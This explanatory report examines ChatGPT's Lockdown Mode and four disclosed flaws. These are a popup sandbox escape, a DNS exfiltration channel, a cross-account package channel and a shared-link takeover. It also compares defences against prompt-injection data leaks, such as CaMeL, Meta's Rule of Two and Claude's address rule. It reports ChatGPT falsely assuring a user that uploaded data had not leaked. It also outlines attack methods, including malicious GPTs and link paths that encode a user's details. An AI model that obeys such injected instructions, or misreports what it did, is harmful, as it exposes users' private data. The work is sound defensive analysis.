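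In some places OpenAI already limits users' choices instead of relying on a warning that an employee in a hurry could click past. "Allow all actions" is missing from the standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus for apps, though it may be available for an individual app or account. When an app asks for approval, members of managed workspaces can't choose to allow its actions permanently.

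## Security flaws found in ChatGPT since the launch

On 5 November 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take data out of a ChatGPT conversation while Lockdown Mode was on. OpenAI had fixed it seven weeks earlier, on 18 September. Researchers disclosed three other serious flaws in ChatGPT between March and October, but there is no sign that anyone tested those with Lockdown Mode on.

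### The HTML preview

Check Point found the weakness in the HTML preview, which displays web code as a working page inside the chat. If Maria Lopez asks ChatGPT to design a menu page for her catering business, she can look at the page without saving the code and opening it in a browser. ChatGPT gained these previews in February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* points out that the previews aren't on OpenAI's published list of restrictions. The list does include network access for Canvas code, a similar danger in a different part of the product.

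A web page can contain a program, and a hostile prompt can influence what that program does, so OpenAI ran previews in a sandbox made of two nested frames. The sandbox kept the page away from ChatGPT's main window and cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. If the page tried to load something from outside, ChatGPT asked the user to approve it. iGuRu.gr's *Κενό ασφαλείας στο ChatGPT* (2026) includes a screenshot of a Lockdown Mode warning about an attempt to reach an outside resource, so the mode probably applied to some requests from previews, even though the list doesn't include them.

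The gap was in how the preview handled popup windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a popup, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups and let them escape the sandbox. Check Point's researchers found a way to open a popup that ChatGPT didn't intercept. It opened outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions didn't apply.

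Ordinary software enforced the rule, as OpenAI had promised, but the rule didn't cover every way of opening a window. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode builds on its other protections, including sandboxing, so a flaw in the sandbox can also weaken Lockdown Mode.

### What an attacker could do

An attack could start with a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a malicious GPT. A GPT here is a version of ChatGPT that someone has customised with their own instructions and files and can share. In the most serious demonstration, a user chatted with a malicious GPT, and it sent the messages to a server the researchers controlled. This happened without the user seeing anything unusual or approving anything.

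That demonstration used a desktop app that Check Point calls ChatGPT Classic, where a popup could open without a click. Browsers normally block unrequested popups, so a victim using ChatGPT in a browser had to click inside the preview first. For malware, the browser was riskier in one respect, because it didn't block automatic downloads.

| Attack | In the desktop app | In a browser |
|---|---|---|
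| Sending chat messages to the attacker | No click, once the user was chatting with the malicious GPT | A click inside the preview to open the popup, though Check Point demonstrated the theft only on the desktop |
| Delivering malware | A click on a download link, for example in a fake ChatGPT update | A click inside the preview, after which the download could start by itself |
| Stealing a password | The user had to type it into a fake login page | No demonstration reported |

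The fake update was convincing because the popup kept ChatGPT's icon and the attacker could choose the popup's title. The researchers could also sign the user out of the desktop app, giving them a good reason to enter a password. The browser version of the malware attack could also affect people without a ChatGPT account if they opened a shared chat.

Check Point calls the theft of messages "zero-click", which is accurate but slightly overstates the attack, because the victim still had to choose the malicious GPT and talk to it. Lockdown Mode is mainly meant for hostile text in an email, a file or a web page that the user has good reason to read. None of the published accounts describes a bypass that started with such text. One may well have been possible, since hostile text in a file can also lead ChatGPT to write a web page, but Check Point's demonstration doesn't prove it.

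### Did the flaw expose the entire chat history?

Duggan (2026) writes in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* that a malicious GPT could send out the "whole chat history". The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* also refers to "access to entire chat history", but the article doesn't describe such access. Duggan is the better source for the claim, having read Check Point's full report.

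The phrase could mean every message in the conversation with the malicious GPT, or every conversation in the user's account. The first seems much more likely. iGuRu.gr, whose article reads like a Greek version of Check Point's own announcement, describes a GPT that sent conversation messages to the attacker's server while the user was chatting. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* also refers only to chat messages. Nobody describes the GPT opening the user's older conversations.

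Suppose a lawyer discussed a merger with ChatGPT and later tried a malicious recipe GPT. On the narrower reading, the attacker would have received only the lawyer's recipe questions. But if the lawyer had entered a password on the fake login page, the attacker might have been able to sign in and read everything, including the merger discussion, unless the account also required a second check, such as a code from a phone.

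### The repair and OpenAI's reply

On 18 September OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the permissions that let popups open and leave the preview's sandbox. Check Point retried its technique and found that it no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

This fix looks stronger than OpenAI's first one for ShadowLeak, which left ChatGPT able to contact the attacker's server. Here OpenAI removed the permission itself, so finding another way to request a popup shouldn't help an attacker.

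According to Check Point, OpenAI's reply was about the fix. Duggan lists several unknowns, including how long the gap existed and how many people had Lockdown Mode on at the time. If the gap existed when previews arrived in February, organisations using Lockdown Mode were exposed for about seven months, and people with personal accounts for up to 15 weeks.

In early December, OpenAI's list of restrictions still didn't mention HTML previews. Adding them would help, because users can't tell from the list whether Lockdown Mode is supposed to control what a preview does or leave previews unaffected.

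### The DNS channel

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code and analyses data. OpenAI had blocked the sandbox from contacting websites, but the sandbox could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as `soup-recipes.example` into the numerical address of a server. A request to look up a name can pass from server to server until it reaches one that an attacker runs. The request can carry data in the name it looks up, like the web address that contained Maria's name and street.

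To demonstrate this, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results, described some symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment.

An attacker could choose to take the user's messages, text from uploaded files, or conclusions ChatGPT had drawn from them. The conclusions are probably the most worrying, because ChatGPT can reduce a 30-page contract to the one line a thief wants, such as whether the client will settle and for how much. A channel that carries little data makes the whole contract harder to steal, but it does less to protect a single line.

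ChatGPT's training didn't prevent the theft. The model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so it didn't refuse or warn the user. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently replied that it hadn't, so asking it is a poor way to find out about a leak.

The researchers could also use the same channel to send commands into the sandbox and receive the results, without anything appearing in the chat. This went beyond stealing text, because it gave them control of the temporary machine on which ChatGPT was running code.

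When Check Point reported the flaw, OpenAI replied that it had already found the underlying problem. It finished the fix on 20 February 2026, one week after Lockdown Mode launched, and Check Point published its report on 30 March. The report doesn't mention Lockdown Mode, so it is unknown whether the mode would have stopped the leak during the week when both existed. The mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, so turning it on wouldn't have removed this sandbox. OpenAI may have applied stricter network rules to the sandbox for Lockdown Mode users, but there is no evidence either way.

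### The cross-account channel

On 8 September, ten days before OpenAI fixed the popup flaw, Check Point Research published another report on ChatGPT's code sandboxes by the same researcher, Alexey Bukhteyev. This time the data went from one ChatGPT account to another.

Code often needs extra software packages to run. OpenAI supplied these through an internal package service so that its sandboxes wouldn't fetch them from the open internet. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that sandboxes belonging to different accounts couldn't contact one another, but they could all reach this service. They could also attach notes to the packages there and read notes left by sandboxes from other accounts. Check Point compares the result to a shared clipboard.

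In the demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT. When the victim sent one ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it normally but also retrieved email data and passed it to the attacker's account. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the hostile instructions could come from a prompt the victim pasted in, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. The data the attacker could take depended on what the victim's session could already access.

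OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service Check Point identified. The channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report, though the exact date is unclear.

Neither news report mentions a test with Lockdown Mode on, and its effect is harder to guess here than with the DNS flaw. On a personal account, the mode might have blocked live access to Gmail. A setting that limits outbound requests may do less against the rest of the attack, because the attacker didn't need their own server and the data could stay on OpenAI's systems until they read it in another ChatGPT account. Blocking Gmail also wouldn't have protected a secret that was already in the conversation, such as one in an uploaded lease.

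eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" setting for connected apps. This could have given the victim a useful clue, since a request to search Gmail would look odd after a question about the weather. It would have been less useful if the victim had just asked for a summary of the day's email.

### The shared-link account takeover

In late October, Parameter Labs described a second flaw in the HTML preview. An attacker could create a malicious conversation, publish it with ChatGPT's sharing feature and send someone the link. The Hacker News reports that the victim had to click the preview once, but also that some previews opened automatically. The attacker's code then ran as though it were part of ChatGPT's website, with access to the victim's signed-in session.

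Check Point told The Hacker News that this was a different vulnerability in the same component as the Lockdown Mode bypass. The popup flaw let content into a window outside the sandbox. The takeover went further, because the attacker's code could make requests to ChatGPT on the victim's behalf. A signed-in user can normally open old conversations, so the phrase "entire chat history" would fit the takeover better.

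It is unclear what OpenAI did about this flaw and when. There is also no report of a test with Lockdown Mode on. The mode might not have helped much, because the requests went to ChatGPT's own site, which a user's browser has to contact for ChatGPT to work. Until this is clearer, it seems sensible to avoid opening previews in chats shared by strangers.

| Flaw | Component | Data exposed | Fix | Effect of Lockdown Mode |
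|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode bypass | HTML preview | Chat messages, and passwords typed into a fake login page | OpenAI removed the popup permissions on 18 September 2026 | Tested: the attack worked with the mode on |
| DNS channel | Sandbox for code and data analysis | Messages, uploaded files and ChatGPT's conclusions | OpenAI finished its fix on 20 February 2026 | Unknown |
| Cross-account channel | Internal package service | Whatever the victim's session could access, including Gmail | OpenAI shut down the service; exact date unclear | Unknown |
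| Shared-link takeover | HTML preview | The victim's signed-in account | Details unclear | Unknown |

### Why the restrictions missed these routes

A deterministic control works only on the routes it covers, and these four attacks took different routes. The DNS flaw let data leave OpenAI's sandbox through a system computers use to find one another. The popup opened on the user's own device. The cross-account channel could keep the data inside OpenAI, and the account takeover used the same website the victim was using.

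OpenAI's promise that cached browsing sends no live requests out of its network applied only to browsing on OpenAI's machines. The popup was not part of browsing and did not run on those machines, so the promise could have been true even while the popup was sending out a user's messages.

New features make ChatGPT harder to secure. Two of the four flaws are in the HTML preview, which was released in the same month as Lockdown Mode but wasn't on its list of restrictions. Developers who add a feature have to know every existing rule and check whether the feature offers a way around it. Rehberger raised the same concern about Safe Url.

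Reviewing new features wouldn't have been enough, though, because name lookups and package services are background parts of the system that nobody would have listed as ChatGPT features. OpenAI also has to examine what data its existing components can carry, including those never meant to carry user data.

OpenAI could block everything at the boundary except what ChatGPT needs, so that a forgotten feature has no access by default. This would probably have caught the DNS flaw. It would have helped less with the other three, because guarding a single boundary can't stop every leak. Part of ChatGPT runs on the user's device, and the cross-account channel didn't have to cross OpenAI's boundary.

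*ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* approves of trading features for more safety, but argues that customers who accept a slower and narrower product are entitled to restrictions that apply wherever their data can go. This is a fair standard, and OpenAI didn't meet it for some time before 18 September.

Lockdown Mode is still useful despite the bypass. An attacker who could once have used live browsing or a web image now needs an undiscovered software flaw as well as a way to fool the model. Such a flaw is also easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow hostile instructions. OpenAI could remove two permissions for everyone at once, and Check Point could confirm that the attack had stopped working, but no comparable change would make GPT-6 Sol resist every hidden instruction.

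Duggan advises organisations to record Lockdown Mode as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee, which seems right. A law firm might reasonably allow client documents in ChatGPT with the mode on, but it should also keep unfamiliar GPTs and shared chats out of the accounts used for those documents.

### Demonstrations and known attacks

Researchers revealed all four flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals used Check Point's three. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that nobody had found malicious use of the DNS channel. Security Arsenal reported no confirmed abuse of the cross-account flaw at the time of its article, and Duggan knew of no abuse of the Lockdown Mode bypass.

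This is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have had little to notice. In Check Point's demonstrations, the stolen data left silently while ChatGPT answered normally. An employer might not have noticed either. Security Arsenal explains that in the cross-account attack, a company's monitoring tools would show traffic to OpenAI, which nearly every company that uses ChatGPT allows. OpenAI is much better placed to search its own records for past misuse, at least for the two flaws in its sandboxes.

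Criminals have already abused ChatGPT's shared pages in a simpler way. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a campaign called LLMShare, which the company Push Security disclosed on 29 May. The attackers used online ads and a real ChatGPT shared page showing a fake notice about heavy traffic. The notice urged visitors to download a desktop app from a site the attackers controlled. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, appears to describe the same campaign.

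The LLMShare attackers used a feature that was working normally, on a web address that people had reason to trust, so they didn't need a prompt injection or a broken sandbox. Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict conversation sharing, and in any case the attackers were targeting the visitor's computer rather than the contents of a chat. The campaign makes Check Point's fake ChatGPT update a more believable threat, because criminals were already using much the same trick.

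Check Point sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the advice it gives. Its post *When AI Trust Breaks* argues that AI "requires an independent security layer on top". That interest gives less reason to doubt the flaws it reported, which are well supported. OpenAI confirmed the DNS problem and changed its systems in response to the popup flaw.

Whether an extra layer of security is worthwhile depends on where the data travels. The popup sent messages from the user's device, so a company that blocked unfamiliar sites on its network might have stopped it. Such blocking couldn't have stopped the DNS leak, which started on OpenAI's machines, and would have been unlikely to stop the cross-account channel. A customer considering an extra layer could ask the seller which of these attacks it would have blocked.

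## Other ways to keep an AI assistant from leaking data

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode tries to stop private data from getting out, though it still lets hostile text in. Other designs intervene at other points, and each has a different drawback for the user.

### Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple introduced a setting also called Lockdown Mode in 2022. It protects iPhones, iPads and Macs against mercenary spyware, which private companies develop for governments to use against particular people. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* describes the setting as an "extreme, optional protection" and says most people never face such an attack.

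With Apple's Lockdown Mode on, the Messages app blocks most attachments other than images and stops showing link previews. Apple also restricts web browsing, and some apps and websites lose features. These limits mostly act at the start of an attack, since a malicious file can't do much if the phone doesn't open it. Apple can block incoming material because a phone is still useful without most attachments, but ChatGPT wouldn't be much use to the lawyers and executives OpenAI has in mind if it didn't read documents.

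The evidence that Apple's Lockdown Mode works is good, though it is mostly an absence of known failures. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) quotes an Apple spokesperson who was not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the mode on. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's security lab, said he and his colleagues hadn't seen evidence of one either. His statement carries more weight because Amnesty doesn't profit from iPhone sales. The headline is stronger than either statement supports, since spyware is designed to stay hidden and some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

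The iPhone's Lockdown Mode may also help when somebody else has the phone. Schneier (2026) discusses one such case in *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter*, and a reader commenting on the post credits the mode with keeping the FBI out of reporter Hannah Natanson's iPhone.

Apple's record covers nearly four years and some very capable attackers, which makes it more impressive than that of ChatGPT's mode. The two records are hard to compare directly, though, because Check Point bypassed ChatGPT's mode in a demonstration, while Apple and Amnesty are talking about real attacks.

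### The address rule in Claude

Anthropic's assistant Claude opens web pages with a tool called `web_fetch`, but can't use it to open an address it has made up. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which describes the version for developers, the address must already have appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results.

Hostile text could lead Claude to put together the invented soup address that ended in Maria Lopez's name and street, but the tool rejects it because Maria never typed it and no search returned it. This deterministic control is simpler than Safe Url because the software only has to compare the address with text it already has, and doesn't need an index of the public web.

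The rule depends on where addresses come from, which isn't always clear in practice. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison pointed out that many applications paste untrusted content into what Claude receives as the user's message. An email application might paste in a whole email, and every link in it would then count as an address the user had supplied. The developer version also accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools.

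In July, Willison (2026) reported a more direct gap that Ayush Paul had found in the Claude app. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website with many links, and the route Claude took through them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier chats. The site supplied every address, so Claude never broke the rule. ZombieAgent had exploited much the same weakness in ChatGPT.

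Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account. The fix also limits Claude, because a useful page is often one link away from the page that a search returns, and Claude can no longer follow that link. Developers may want to check which rule their version of the tool applies, since Anthropic's documentation from before the fix lists addresses from earlier fetches as permitted.

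Some data can still leak after the fix. An attacker who owned all ten results of a search, which would take a lot of work, could learn up to log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits from Claude's choice among them. Anthropic warns of "residual risk" and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can also cap the number of fetches, which has no default limit, or allow only certain domains.

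Willison considers the domain list a much stronger protection, provided that nobody can use the listed domains to collect data. That condition is hard to meet. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, had a domain list that included Anthropic's own service. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that hostile text could make the agent upload files to an attacker's account on that service. A similar case that month involved Superhuman, an email assistant that allowed images from a Google domain. Google Forms uses the same domain, and anyone can create a form that stores whatever it receives. Superhuman quickly fixed the flaw.

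### Settings from Google and Microsoft

Most of the protections Google describes for its assistant, Gemini, are on by default. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* explains that Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses and removes links that look suspicious. For Gmail, Docs and the other Workspace products, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also describes user confirmations and rules about which tools Gemini may use together. Google keeps these rules in one central system, so it can block a newly discovered attack by changing a setting, without waiting to retrain a model.

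Gemini in Chrome needs tighter limits because it can act on websites where the user is signed in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that restricts an agent to the sites relevant to its task. The agent can read some of these sites, and click or type only on a smaller set. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe has no reason to open the user's bank site, so hostile text in a recipe shouldn't be able to send it there. Google simplified the first version to track only the sites where the agent can both read and act.

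A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. The critic can still make mistakes because it is a model. Ordinary software checks any web address the agent writes itself, and Chrome opens the address only if it is a known public one. This check resembles Safe Url and presumably has the same weakness with public pages.

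Microsoft lets administrators limit what its assistant reads, whereas OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits how data can leave ChatGPT. Administrators can stop Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft 365, from using any email that came from outside the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot could not find a message from Google about payments, even though it was still in the inbox. The setting would hide a hostile email from a stranger in the same way.

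So would nearly everything else that customers and suppliers send. The rule also applies to old messages, so Copilot may give a different answer to a question it answered well the day before. Sister companies with their own Microsoft 365 accounts can count as outsiders too. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests limiting the rule to accounts that attackers are likely to target, such as those of executives. OpenAI gives much the same advice about Lockdown Mode.

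The rule is off by default and still in preview. Microsoft first planned a general release for July but has moved it to late January 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). Even with the rule on, hostile text can still arrive in a shared file. Microsoft identifies outsiders by the sender's domain, so a stranger's email would presumably get through if a colleague forwarded it.

Administrators can also restrict what data Microsoft Copilot sends out. One policy stops Copilot from searching the web, and another rejects prompts that contain sensitive information such as social security numbers. Copilot doesn't answer a rejected prompt or send any of its data to a web search. These policies help against careless employees, but checking the user's prompt does less against an injection, because the user's own words are harmless.

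Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks, shows how hard it is to identify every way data can leak. It could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that those emails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule of thumb for developers who build AI agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and a similar rule for Google's Chromium browser. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

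- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work on its own. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check.

The last property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's, which covers only ways to send data out. In testing, OpenAI's automated attacker used an email to make an agent resign on its user's behalf. That attack steals no data, but Meta's rule still applies to it because a resignation changes something.

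Meta gives the example of a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this in three ways.

| What the developer limits | How Email-Bot then works | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads email only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It ignores new customers and anyone else it doesn't know |
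| Private data | It has no access to sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment | It can't help with the real inbox |
| Outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The user has to read the drafts |

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode likewise limits outside communication. Limiting who can send messages to the assistant can still let attacks through, because a close friend can forward a hostile message or lose control of an account.

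The rule is more practical because it applies "within one session." An agent can browse the web without private data, then permanently shut off all communication and open the private files. Users can do something similar by hand. This is why Maria was safer looking up local rents in a new chat, as long as ChatGPT's memory didn't carry her budget into it.

Meta doesn't treat the rule as a complete defence. A user may approve a request without reading it, and hostile text can still cause an agent that follows the rule to give a wrong answer. The rule also offers little help with background jobs, because nobody is there to approve requests. Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually supervise those jobs, but the safeguard would then depend on a model's judgement again.

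### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025. Their design can let an agent have all three of Meta's properties but limits how they combine. It develops an earlier idea of Willison's, in which one model makes decisions without reading untrusted text, and another reads that text but can't take actions.

Suppose that Maria asks an assistant to send her signed lease to the address in the emails about the kitchen. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

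1. A planning model sees only Maria's request. It writes a short computer program: find the emails about the kitchen, extract the address, send the lease to it.
2. The software runs the program. When it needs to understand an email, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
3. The software records where each value came from. The address carries a label showing that it came from an email, and the lease carries one showing that it is private.
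4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules that the developer wrote. A rule might allow private documents to go only to addresses that Maria typed or has in her contacts.

If a hostile email contains instructions to forward her bank statements as well, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and other papers call this protecting the control flow, which is the choice and order of actions.

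A cleverer attacker would make the email appear to be about the kitchen and give their own address in it. The program would then run as planned but send the lease to the attacker. Only the labels and rules can prevent that. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also separates the two protections this way and notes that CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, combine them.

The rules in the last step are deterministic, but a person has to write them, and may make them too strict for the assistant to reply to a new customer or too loose to stop it from sending the lease to the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* observes that systems of this type often make exceptions to their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. It also criticises the fixed split between two models as rigid. For example, nobody can write the plan for a request such as "do whatever the landlord's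 email asks" without reading the email.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a general agent design that fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A monitor then allows or denies every tool call, including calls to read an email or web page. Developers can also add a component that tries to remove instructions from incoming text.

### Test results for CaMeL

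Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, Slack, travel bookings and cloud files while exposed to text written to divert it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure on this benchmark than several common defences, including marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and limiting which tools the agent has. CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent, but the loss is comparatively modest.

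A filter that looks for hostile text can interfere much more with ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the agent completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Without the filter, the model had already resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks, so the small gain in protection did not justify the drop in completed tasks.

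CaMeL is less effective when the attacker corrupts the data but not the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it with 108 attacks in which untrusted text imitated trusted fields, such as a message's sender.

| Version of the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 49.1% |
| CaMeL with separate models but no data rules | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with data rules | 23.1% |

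Separating the models halved the success rate, but the quarantined model still extracted wrong values from the disguised text. The data rules helped only slightly, probably because many of these attacks didn't need to send anything anywhere forbidden. These attacks target a known weak point, so 23.1% isn't CaMeL's general failure rate. But it is far too high to call the problem solved, and developers who adopt CaMeL still need a quarantined model that is hard to fool.

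### Summarising an inbox and looking up a company

Suppose Maria's inbox contains three new emails: a bank notice with her balance, a quote from a supplier, Harbour Linen, and a message from a stranger. The stranger's message contains hidden instructions for the assistant to open a web address on the stranger's server, with Maria's balance added to the end of the address. Maria asks the assistant for a summary of the inbox and some information about Harbour Linen.

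The table assumes that the model follows the hidden text whenever it can see it, and that each design works as intended.

| Design | Summarising the inbox | Looking up Harbour Linen | Opening the stranger's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with default settings | Allowed | Allowed on the live web | Blocked, or Maria sees a warning and decides |
| ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode | Allowed if the email app still works | Allowed, but only from cached pages | Blocked |
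| Claude's address rule | Allowed | Allowed through search results | Blocked, because Claude wrote the address |
| Copilot without external email | Allowed, but the summary omits all three emails | Maria has to type the company's name herself | Copilot never sees the instruction |
| Gemini in Chrome | Allowed | Allowed if the site seems relevant to the task | Blocked, because the address isn't a known public one |
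| Rule of Two | Allowed in a session that can't contact outsiders | Maria approves the search, or uses a new session without the inbox | Blocked, or Maria has to approve it |
| CaMeL | Allowed | Depends on the rule for data from the inbox | Blocked, because the plan has no such step |

Every design stops this crude attack. They differ more in how much of Maria's request the assistant can still carry out. Copilot's rule is the worst for her because the bank, the supplier and the stranger are all outsiders. In a large company where most email is internal, users might hardly notice the same rule.

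A better attacker would prepare a set of public pages, one for each range of bank balances, and include their addresses in the email. Safe Url would let ChatGPT open the matching page if OpenAI had indexed it. Chrome's address check would probably allow it too, so blocking the leak would depend on the critic detecting that the page is unrelated to linen. With Claude, the outcome depends on how the developer's application passes on the email, because the addresses might count as ones the user supplied. Lockdown Mode still blocks the leak, since ChatGPT would read at most a cached copy. CaMeL should block it too, if the plan looks up a company by name and never opens links from the inbox.

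The company lookup is harder to secure because Maria wants it, and it requires her assistant to take a name from a private inbox and use it in a search. Hostile text could make CaMeL's quarantined model return "Harbour Linen" with her bank balance attached, and the planned search would then include both. Blocking any search that uses text from the inbox would leave Maria without an answer, while a looser rule would let the balance reach the search provider, though not necessarily the stranger. Asking Maria to approve the exact search terms seems the best compromise, since two words are much easier to check than a long email or a web address.

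Approval doesn't help if a search term is secret. A lawyer working on an unannounced merger might not want any outside search company to see the target's name, even in a harmless-looking query. With Lockdown Mode's cached browsing, the lawyer gives up current information about the target but doesn't reveal an interest in it to websites.
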